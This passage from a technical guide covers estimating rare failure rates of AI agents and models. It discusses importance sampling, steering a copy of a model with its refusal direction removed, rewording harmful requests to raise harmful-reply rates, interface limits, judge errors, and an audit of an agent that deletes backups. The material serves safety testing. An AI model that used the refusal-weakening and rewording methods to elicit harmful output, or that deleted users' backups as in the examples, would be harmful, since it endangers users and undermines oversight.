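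Testers could once supply a partial answer for Claude models to continue, which is called prefilling. Anthropic's 2025 guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended it for controlling the format of a reply. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), prefilling can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October 2026. Anthropic also rejects it on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. OpenAI's reference page describes a supplied assistant message as something the model generated in an earlier interaction, so a partial answer sent this way counts as a previous turn.

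### Which partial access is enough

Suppose the proposal is the closed model with an extra instruction in its prompt, and the target is the same model without that instruction. If the interface returns log-probabilities only for sampled tokens, the tester has the denominator of each weight but not the numerator, which is the probability of the same tokens without the instruction. Log-probabilities from the target's own runs don't help, because they cover only the target's own outputs, which are almost never failures.

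An interface that scores any supplied text under any supplied prompt is enough to compute the weights for a prompted proposal. An interface that allows prefilling and lists the most likely next tokens with their probabilities also works, but it is slow. The tester supplies the first part of the proposal's response, asks the target for one more token, looks up the proposal's next token in the list, and repeats, so a 300-token response takes 300 requests. If the token isn't in the list, the tester knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the last token listed. Using that value makes the weight too large, by a factor of 1,000 if the last listed token has probability 10⁻⁵ and the missing one 10⁻⁸.

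The list of alternatives is enough when the first token of a message decides the outcome. Suppose an agent approves or rejects payments with a single word, without reasoning first. The tester runs the target up to the decision 500 times, reads the probability of approval from the list each time and takes the average. If that probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ in every history, a few requests give the failure rate, whereas naive Monte Carlo would need about 33 million runs for a 10% error.

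### Letting the developer compute the weights

The developer of a closed model has the token probabilities, and an evaluator with deep enough access could get them too. A tester could write the failure definition and the extra instruction, run the model with that instruction through the ordinary interface, and judge whether each run failed. The developer would then look up the stored tokens, including the hidden reasoning, compute their probability with and without the instruction, and return one log weight per run.

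This keeps the method exact, but the tester has to trust numbers they can't recompute. As a partial check, the tester can find a short answer that the model gives about 5% of the time with reasoning off, count how often it appears in 2,000 ordinary requests, and compare that share with the probability the developer reports. A large mismatch would suggest different sampling settings or a different version of the model.

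The scoring must also match the whole deployed system, not only the model. For example, OpenAI runs misuse classifiers that can block a response while a GPT-5.6 model is generating it. The developer has to apply these classifiers to the proposal's runs, because a harmful response they would have blocked should not count as a failure.

If the tester uses their own open model as the proposal, that model splits text into different tokens than the target does. The developer can score the text in the target's standard split. The tester should then count only failures in which the open model also used its own standard split. Otherwise the sum can include the same text once for each way of splitting it. The estimate leaves out any failures the target writes in non-standard splits, so it is slightly low.

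### Using an open model in place of the target

A tester without the developer's help could compute the weights with an open model of similar ability. This gives a valid estimate of the open model's failure rate, but the estimate applies to the closed model only if the two models fail equally often, and the evidence is against this. For the request about gender described earlier, Angell and colleagues estimated failure rates for two open models that differed by a factor of more than 10,000.

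Training the open model to imitate the closed one wouldn't solve the problem, because the closed model's ordinary outputs contain almost no failures and so provide almost no information about how often it fails. Two models could behave identically in 10,000 runs even if one fails once in 10,000 runs on average and the other never fails. Small errors in the imitating model's log-probabilities would also add up over long runs, as numerical differences between engines do.

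An open model is still useful for finding ways a closed model might fail. The tester can read the open model's failures, write prompts that lead the closed model toward the same situations, and see whether it fails too.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

A classifier can estimate a probability ratio from samples alone. The tester collects equal numbers of runs from the target and the proposal, then trains the classifier to tell which model produced a run. If the classifier assigns probability c to a run having come from the target, the run's estimated weight is c / (1 − c). The weight would be exact if c were the true probability.

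When failures are rare, the training data contain too few target failures for the classifier to learn from. The example agent deletes files once in 10,000 runs, and its proposal does so once in five. In 10,000 runs of each, the target produces about one deletion and the proposal about 2,000. If the target produces exactly one, a well-calibrated classifier gives deletions odds of 1 to 2,000, or a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁴. This weight is correct, but it depends on a single target run, and the resulting estimate is the same as naive Monte Carlo's. In 37% of such samples the target produces no deletions, and the classifier cannot learn the weight.

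An estimator could do better by learning from harmless runs how the proposal and the target differ, for instance in how they word commands, and assuming that they differ in the same way when they fail. That assumption may not hold, because the tester built the proposal to differ from the target most in failures.

### Repeating the next action many times

An agent calls the model repeatedly, so a tester can send the same history many times and count how often the target takes a particular action next. The count replaces the log-probability. If the action has probability p, K draws give it a relative standard error of about 1/√(Kp). An action with probability 10⁻⁴ needs

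K ≈ 100 / 10⁻⁴ = 1,000,000

draws for a 10% error. That is as many as naive Monte Carlo needs for a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, although each draw is one response and not a whole run.

Resampling helps more when a failure takes several moderately unlikely steps. Suppose an agent deletes backups only after it wrongly notes that they are temporary files and then gains administrator permissions. If each of the three steps has probability 1% given the one before, the failure rate is one in a million. Estimating each step's probability to within 10% takes 10,000 draws, so 30,000 draws estimate the failure rate to within about 17%. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 33 million runs for the same precision.

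A response with a few hundred tokens of reasoning will almost never occur twice word for word, so the tester has to decide which responses count as the same action, for example by grouping all those that list the large files on the disk. Reweighting by the target's probability for each group divided by the proposal's gives the failure rate of a hybrid agent, which chooses actions as the target does but words them as the proposal does. This rate equals the target's only if nothing later in the run depends on the wording, or if both models word the action in the same way.

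Grouping responses by action can cause large errors. Suppose the target and the proposal both always start by listing the large files, so the ratio for that action is 1. In one run out of 1,000, the target also remarks that the backups look temporary, while the proposal does so in half its runs. Both models delete the backups in one tenth of the runs with this remark and never delete them without it. The true failure rate is 10⁻⁴, but the grouped estimate is 0.05, which is 500 times too high. The tester can avoid this error by continuing each run from one of the target's own responses in the chosen group, so that the wording also comes from the target.

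Closed interfaces limit which histories a tester can send. Claude Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November 2026, always reasons, and Anthropic returns an error if a request includes a reasoning block that comes after a changed system prompt or message. A tester therefore can't generate a history with an extra instruction, delete the instruction, and see what the target would do next. Anthropic also rejects reasoning blocks that have been edited, reordered or partly dropped. A tester can still resend an unchanged history, and on 7 October Anthropic made this cheaper on Claude Sonnet 5.5 by cutting the price of rereading a stored prompt to a twentieth of the normal input price.

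Repeated draws must also be independent. Since 3 November 2026, text from some Claude models has carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies it as machine-written. Some watermarking schemes choose each token with a pseudo-random rule based on the preceding text, so identical histories can produce similar responses. Anthropic's release notes don't describe its scheme, but a tester could check for an unusual number of exact repeats.

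### Extrapolating from weakened versions of the model

The extrapolation method that did better than untuned importance sampling on Qwen 3 4B, described earlier, needs no importance weights. It is called Logit Path Extrapolation. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities. The method mixes the logits of the target and of a copy with its refusal direction removed:

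mixed logit = α × (target's logit) + (1 − α) × (weakened copy's logit)

The mixture is the target at α = 1 and the weakened copy at α = 0. In tests of the method, the logarithm of the rate of harmful replies fell roughly in a straight line as α rose, as long as the rate was below about 50%. The method starts at α = 0.95 and lowers α in steps of 0.05, with ten runs at each value, until at least half the replies are harmful. It then raises α again, with 13 to 100 runs at each value, until no harmful replies appear. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithms of the observed rates and extends the line to α = 1.

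No theory guarantees that the line is straight, and small errors in the counts grow when the tester extends the line to the target. Suppose 50% of replies are harmful at α = 0.3 and one in 100 at α = 0.6. A line through these two points gives a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the target. If three in 100 were harmful at α = 0.6 instead, the line would give 7 × 10⁻⁴, 13 times higher. Fitting more points reduces this error.

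More runs don't help if the weakened copy fails in different ways from the target. In the earlier two-route example, the target usually fails by route B and the copy almost always by route A. If a single token decides the route, A is more common than B in the mixture until α reaches about 0.85. By then, only about one run in 10,000 fails. A tester making 100 runs at each value of α would see only failures by route A, and the line would give an estimate of 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the true rate. Importance sampling with the same copy usually gives the same wrong answer, so agreement between the two methods wouldn't show that the estimate is correct.

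Reweighting requires the logits of both the original and steered models at every token, so it doesn't work through an interface that hides them. A tester without logits could weaken the model with increasingly strong instructions, but would have no measure of how far each prompt is from the deployed one. The extrapolated failure rate would then depend on the numbers the tester assigned to the prompts.

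### Copying promising runs of the target

Weighted Ensemble, the method of Liu and colleagues, needs neither a proposal nor any token probabilities. It keeps a fixed number N of unfinished texts, each with a starting weight of 1/N, and repeats these steps:

1. Continue every text by a few tokens, sampled from the target.
2. Sort the texts into bins, so that texts with similar prospects of ending in failure are together.
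3. Give each occupied bin about the same number of places, and fill them by drawing texts from that bin at random, with replacement, in proportion to their weights.
4. Divide the bin's total weight equally among the texts drawn.

When the texts are complete, the estimate is the total weight of the failures. A promising but rare beginning gets many copies with small weights, while common harmless beginnings get fewer places. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, because step 4 preserves each bin's total weight. It also can't be negative, so the lower limit from Markov's inequality applies to it.

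The choice of bins affects the precision. Ideally, bins would group texts by their probability of ending in failure, but nobody knows that probability. Liu and colleagues grouped texts by the model's internal activations at first and by the judge's score for the unfinished text later on. They tested several versions on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using 14,336 samples per estimate of the probability of a toxic ending, which occurs in about one in 80,000 stories. One version that combined activations and scores was 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Using only the judge's score was 0.38 times as efficient, and using random bins was 0.18 times as efficient.

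Even the better version's estimates had a standard deviation of 1.6 times the true rate. Their average over 40 repetitions was within about 4% of the reference, but that average has a standard error of about 25%, and the reference came from only 13 toxic stories. The comparison is therefore too imprecise to rank methods whose average errors differ by a few percentage points.

On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate, the results depended on how rare the failure was. The estimates varied at least as much as ordinary sampling would for disinformation and hate speech, where 3% to 4% of replies were harmful, but less than half as much for illegal goods, where one reply in 400 was. Each comparison used only five repetitions. The version that uses only the judge's score, which an outsider could use, ranged from slightly less variable than ordinary sampling to about twice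 as variable.

An agent's runs are easier to divide into natural bins than short replies are, because its actions show how far it has got towards the failure. For the agent that must write a wrong note, gain permissions and then delete the backups, a tester might start 1,000 runs, of which about ten write the note. The tester copies these ten until there are 500 and thins the other 990 runs to 500. About five of the 500 copies gain permissions, and the tester copies those until there are 500 again. About five of these then delete the backups, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁷, which gives the correct rate of 10⁻⁶. The relative error is about 70%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 50,000 runs, compared with 100 million for naive Monte Carlo.

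This calculation assumes that the tester knows the steps and can restore the environment for every copy. The gain disappears if the agent decides within a single response, with no earlier sign, to delete the backups. Liu and colleagues can copy a response partway through because they run the models themselves. An outsider testing a closed model that rejects prefilling can only make copies between responses.

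Weighted Ensemble runs can also be reused when the definition of failure changes, because every text comes from the target. In the toxic-story test where the steered proposal's error rose to 58%, the versions of Weighted Ensemble that used activations were off by 1% to 2% on average, and the version that used only the judge's score was off by 14%. However, the new definition in that test was only a looser version of the old one. If a tester later decided to count leaking a password as a failure too, the estimate would still be unbiased but probably no more precise than one from ordinary runs.

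### Choosing a method by access

| What the tester can do | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run and modify the model | Importance sampling, with Weighted Ensemble or extrapolation as a comparison | The proposal or weakened copy may miss a way of failing |
| Score any supplied text | Importance sampling with a prompted proposal | The proposal may quote its instruction |
| Prefill, and see likely alternatives | Score the proposal's tokens one request at a time | Tokens missing from the list make the estimate too high |
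| See likely alternatives only, with reasoning off | Read the probability of a decision made in the first token | Few agents decide this way |
| See only text, but restore the history and environment | Weighted Ensemble between responses | No gain if the failure happens within one response |
| See only text from complete runs | Naive Monte Carlo, or weights from the developer | Rates far below 1/N remain out of reach without the developer |

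## Reporting an estimate and judging one made by others

A reported failure rate should specify the agent, the situation and the failure, because changing any of these can change the rate. For example, "the agent deletes backups in two runs per million" is incomplete. A complete statement would be that a certain version of the agent, with a certain system prompt and scaffold at temperature 0.7, deletes at least one file in the backup directory in about two runs per million when a user asks it, in certain words, to free disk space on a copy of a certain server. This rate covers only the failure the tester defined, so a run in which the agent emailed the backups to a stranger without deleting any would not count as a failure.

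The rate doesn't cover attackers, who choose the input, unless the tester includes them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimate how often a language model breaks its safety policy per turn of conversation when a stated fraction of its users are attackers. The same calculation works for agents. Suppose an agent fails in two runs per million for ordinary users and in 1% of runs for attackers. Attackers add one failure per million runs if they account for one run in 10,000. If they account for one run in 1,000, they add ten, and most failures come from them. A tester who leaves attackers out should say so, and one who includes them should give the assumed fraction, because attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working.

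### How much the wording matters

Even innocuous changes to the input can change the rate a lot. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the target model. They estimated the rate of harmful replies to each rewrite. The table shows one request, about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes.

| Model | Estimate for the original wording | Highest estimate among 25 rewrites |
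|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates favours those that came out too high by chance, so the researchers checked some of them by ordinary sampling, drawing 100 replies to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewrites. For Phi-4 the share rose from 5% to 31%, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 17% to 64%. So the effect is real, although some rewrites also softened the request. One request for help tricking a shop into giving a refund became a question about how to proceed legally, with no mention of a trick.

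Nobody has measured this effect for agents' tasks, but an example shows why it matters. Suppose users ask for a disk clean-up with 25 equally common wordings. The agent deletes backups once in a million runs for 24 of them and once in 100 runs for the remaining one. The average rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁴, but a tester who uses only one wording will most likely report 10⁻⁶.

The tester can avoid this by drawing the wording of each run at random from real user requests. Both models receive the same wording, so its probability cancels in the weight. In 1,000 runs, about 40 would use the dangerous wording. If the proposal fails in a fifth of those, the tester sees about eight heavily weighted failures. The estimate then has a relative error of about 35%, which is small enough to show that 10⁻⁶ is wrong.

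### Forecasting the worst rate on new inputs

A developer may also want to know the highest failure rate among inputs that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They start from the failure probability p of each evaluation query and convert it to a score

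ψ = −ln( −ln p )

which rises with p. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line once ψ is large. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to rarer queries.

A straight line means that the logarithm of p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst 1% of queries have failure probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line continues, the exponent shrinks to 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000 and to 1.78 for the worst in 100,000. These correspond to failure probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%, both higher than any the developer would have measured.

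Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

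In most of these tests, p was the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence containing the instructions. This can be computed in a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers counted failures in 100 to 500 sampled replies per query, and the average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. So few replies can only measure failure probabilities above about 0.2%, so this test covered fairly common failures. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to measure p with less computation.

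Angell and colleagues supply those estimates, but they don't fit a line. They take F(τ), the share of evaluation queries whose estimated rate is at most τ, and compute

probability that at least one of n new queries has a rate above τ = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of evaluation queries have a rate above τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries does. The formula, 1 − F(τ)^n, follows from probability theory if the new queries are independent draws from the same distribution. If no evaluation query exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any n. But with 2,300 evaluation queries, up to 0.13% of all queries could still exceed τ, by the rule of three at 95% confidence.

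The forecasts matched the estimates well on unseen queries, but these queries resembled the ones used to make the forecasts. Angell and colleagues pooled all 7,725 rewrites and split them at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% to represent deployment, so nearly every request had rewrites in both groups. The test shows that the method can forecast rates for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting them for new requests.

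Both forecasting methods assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they did not study shifts between the two, or attackers who adapt to the model. They suggest building evaluation sets from past usage or a small beta test, and updating the forecast during deployment. But an agent that gains access to a new tool will receive tasks unlike any in the old records. Having too few tasks is also a problem for agents, because a fit to the ten highest scores describes the tail only if there are hundreds of other scores. A tester with 20 tasks would be fitting the line to half the scores.

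### When the judge is wrong

Testers often use another language model to decide whether a run failed. Importance sampling then estimates how often the judge would flag the target's runs. If the judge flags a share s of real failures and a share f of harmless runs, the expected estimate is

s × μ + f × (1 − μ)

If the true rate μ is 10⁻⁶ and the judge wrongly flags one ordinary run in 1,000, the expected estimate is about 10⁻³, a thousand times too high. A better proposal doesn't correct this error, because reweighting gives the same expected value for every proposal that covers the target's runs.

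If the judge wrongly flags one ordinary run in 1,000, a single estimate will probably not reveal the problem. Suppose the tester draws 1,000 runs, 30% of them from the target, and the proposal's own runs rarely resemble the target's ordinary ones. The chance that the judge flags none of the 300 target runs is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. The estimate then comes only from the proposal's failures and is close to 10⁻⁶. Otherwise, the judge flags at least one ordinary run with a weight of about 3.3, and the estimate jumps to 0.0033 or more. With a smaller share of target runs, the jumps would be rarer and larger.

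Pinterest has the same problem when it measures the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company samples risky posts more often, has a language model label them, and reweights the results. If 0.1% of views go to rule-breaking posts and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the flags are false. When the daily figure changes suspiciously, the system labels the same posts again and sends expert reviewers the flagged posts that most affect the estimate.

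An agent tester can do the same by having people recheck the flagged runs in order of weight, largest first, until the unread ones hold less than, say, 5% of the total weight. Correcting any mistakes among the unread flags would then lower the estimate by at most 5%. In the example above, reading one transcript is often enough to bring 0.0033 back to about 10⁻⁶. A run counts as zero if it doesn't meet the written definition; otherwise it stays in, however much it raises the estimate. The readers should not see the weight or the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its own labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which pulls human labels towards that verdict.

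The usual alternative is to correct the estimate with a formula. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard version, which solves the equation above for μ:

μ = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

This correction works poorly for rare failures because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. To correct a measured rate of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ with an error of 10⁻⁷, the tester has to know f to within about 10⁻⁷, which takes about 10¹¹ labelled harmless runs. Small calibration sets can also make the correction unreliable at much higher failure rates. In one part of the recommender study, the estimate of f was based on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

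For many agent failures, a program can replace the judge, for example by comparing the backup directory before and after the run. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits set for a task, reports a lower bound that counts only the violations a program can verify. It also reports the rate with the judge's additional flags included, and uses the correction formula only as a sensitivity check.

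Rechecking flagged runs doesn't find the failures the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges of agents that carry out customer transactions over several turns, and puts their recall at about 0.2, measured over types of failure. It concludes that a judge's reported failure rate of 0% sets no upper limit on the true rate unless people also label some of the runs.

The proposal makes missed failures easier to find. Suppose it fails in 20% of runs and the judge catches four out of five failures. Then about one in 21 unflagged runs contains a missed failure, and reading 100 unflagged runs will turn up about five. The tester can then compute the weights of those runs to see how much the missed failures would add to the estimate. If the target fails once in a million runs and the judge misses the same share of failures, finding five in the target's own runs would take about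 25 million transcripts.

Some testers measure a simpler event in place of the real failure, such as whether the agent wrote any command on a list. Wang and colleagues correct for this with

true rate = proxy rate × precision / recall

where precision is the share of proxy events that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the proxy includes. If half the runs with a listed command delete backups, and 80% of deletions use a listed command, the true rate is 0.625 times the proxy rate. Both shares must describe the target's runs. A tester who measures them on the proposal's runs has to reweight those runs first, and recall will still come out too high if the proposal misses a way of deleting files that isn't on the list.

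### What a report should contain

| Item | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, prompt, scaffold, sampling settings, tasks and environment | Whether the rate applies to the deployed agent |
| Failure definition, the judge, and the results of rechecking | Whether harmless runs count as failures, or real ones are missing |
| The proposal and how the tester chose it | Which ways of failing it is likely to miss, and how many other proposals the tester tried |
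| Whether the final runs were fresh | Whether the tester picked a proposal because of a lucky sample and then reused that sample |
| The largest weights among failures and their share of the total | Whether one transcript decides the result |
| Effective sample size among failures | How many equally weighted failures the estimate really rests on |
| An estimate from a second, differently built proposal | Whether the first one neglects a way of failing |
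| Comparison with direct counts where failures are common enough | Whether the scoring code works |
| Total compute, including pilots and training | Whether ordinary sampling would have been cheaper |

Reusing pilot runs for the reported estimate can do more harm than it seems. With the earlier proposal that favours shell commands over scripts, 67% of 400-run batches give an estimate of half the true rate with a small stated error. If the tester draws five batches from this proposal while comparing settings and reports the one with the smallest stated error, the chance of reporting half the true rate rises to over 99%. Reporting the estimate from a fresh batch instead brings the chance back to 67%.

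Pinterest routinely compares estimates from two proposals. When it updates the model that scores posts for risk, it computes the estimate with both the old and new scores and checks that the two estimates agree within their statistical error.

A tester can also use direct counts to check estimates for tasks on which the target never failed in those runs. The tester adds up the estimated rates over all tasks, multiplies by the number of ordinary runs per task, and compares this expected total with the number of failures observed across all tasks. With 40 tasks, an estimated rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for each, and 10,000 ordinary runs per task, the expected total is about two failures. Fifteen failures would show that the estimates are too low, even if most tasks had none.

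The report should also name whoever computed the log-probabilities, since an outside auditor may not be able to recompute them.

### Auditing an estimate of two in a million

Suppose a company reports that its server-maintenance agent deletes backups in 2 × 10⁻⁶ of runs, with a 95% interval from 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate comes from 2,000 runs of a steered copy, and the company says that counting failures directly would have needed 60,000 times as many runs for the same precision. The company plans to use the estimate to support the claim that the agent deletes backups in fewer than one run in 100,000. This claim would be part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

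The auditor first checks what the company measured, which was one clean-up task in one wording, with a language model as the judge. The company built the steering direction from transcripts in which the agent ran a direct delete command. It chose the steering strength with 10,000 pilot runs and then drew 2,000 fresh ones. Counting the pilot runs reduces the saving in runs from a factor of 60,000 to about 10,000, which is still large.

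The weights look acceptable. The judge flagged 400 runs, the largest weight is 5% of the total, and the effective sample size among the flagged runs is 210. These figures are consistent with the stated interval.

The auditor then reads all 400 flagged transcripts. In 60 of them, which hold 15% of the weight, the agent only moved the backups to another disk, which the written definition doesn't count as deletion. Removing these runs lowers the estimate to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. The auditor also reads 100 unflagged transcripts and finds no missed deletions.

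The company has no second proposal, so the auditor builds one by removing the warning about backups from the system prompt. In 1,000 runs, this copy deletes the backups 100 times with a synchronisation command that also removes files missing from the source. The steered copy never did this. Pooling the runs of both proposals gives a rate of 5.7 × 10⁻⁶, almost three times the company's figure and far outside its interval. The synchronisation command accounts for 4 × 10⁻⁶ of that rate.

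The auditor checks the scoring on a version of the task in which the disk is almost full and the agent fails more often. In that version, the target deletes backups in 20 of 8,000 ordinary runs, or 0.25%, and the pooled estimate is 0.22%. The difference is within the sampling error of the count, so the log-probabilities are probably right. Both proposals could still miss some third way of deleting backups in the original task.

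The audit doesn't support the company's claim. Its estimate of 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ is below one in 100,000, but it covers only the two known ways of deleting backups. The company also has 3,000 ordinary runs of the original task without a deletion, but these only show that the rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Showing by direct counting that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 runs without a deletion. The two known ways alone would be expected to cause one or two deletions in that many runs, so the company would need well over a million.

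The estimate does support the claim that the agent needs more protection. A lower limit computed from the individual weights, using the method described earlier, is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. If customers run this task 100,000 times a day, the agent will delete someone's backups at least once every two or three days on average. The company could use this in its safety case to justify making the backup directory read-only for the agent. The case would then depend on evidence that the agent can't get around the write protection, which the company can test with both the delete and synchronisation commands.
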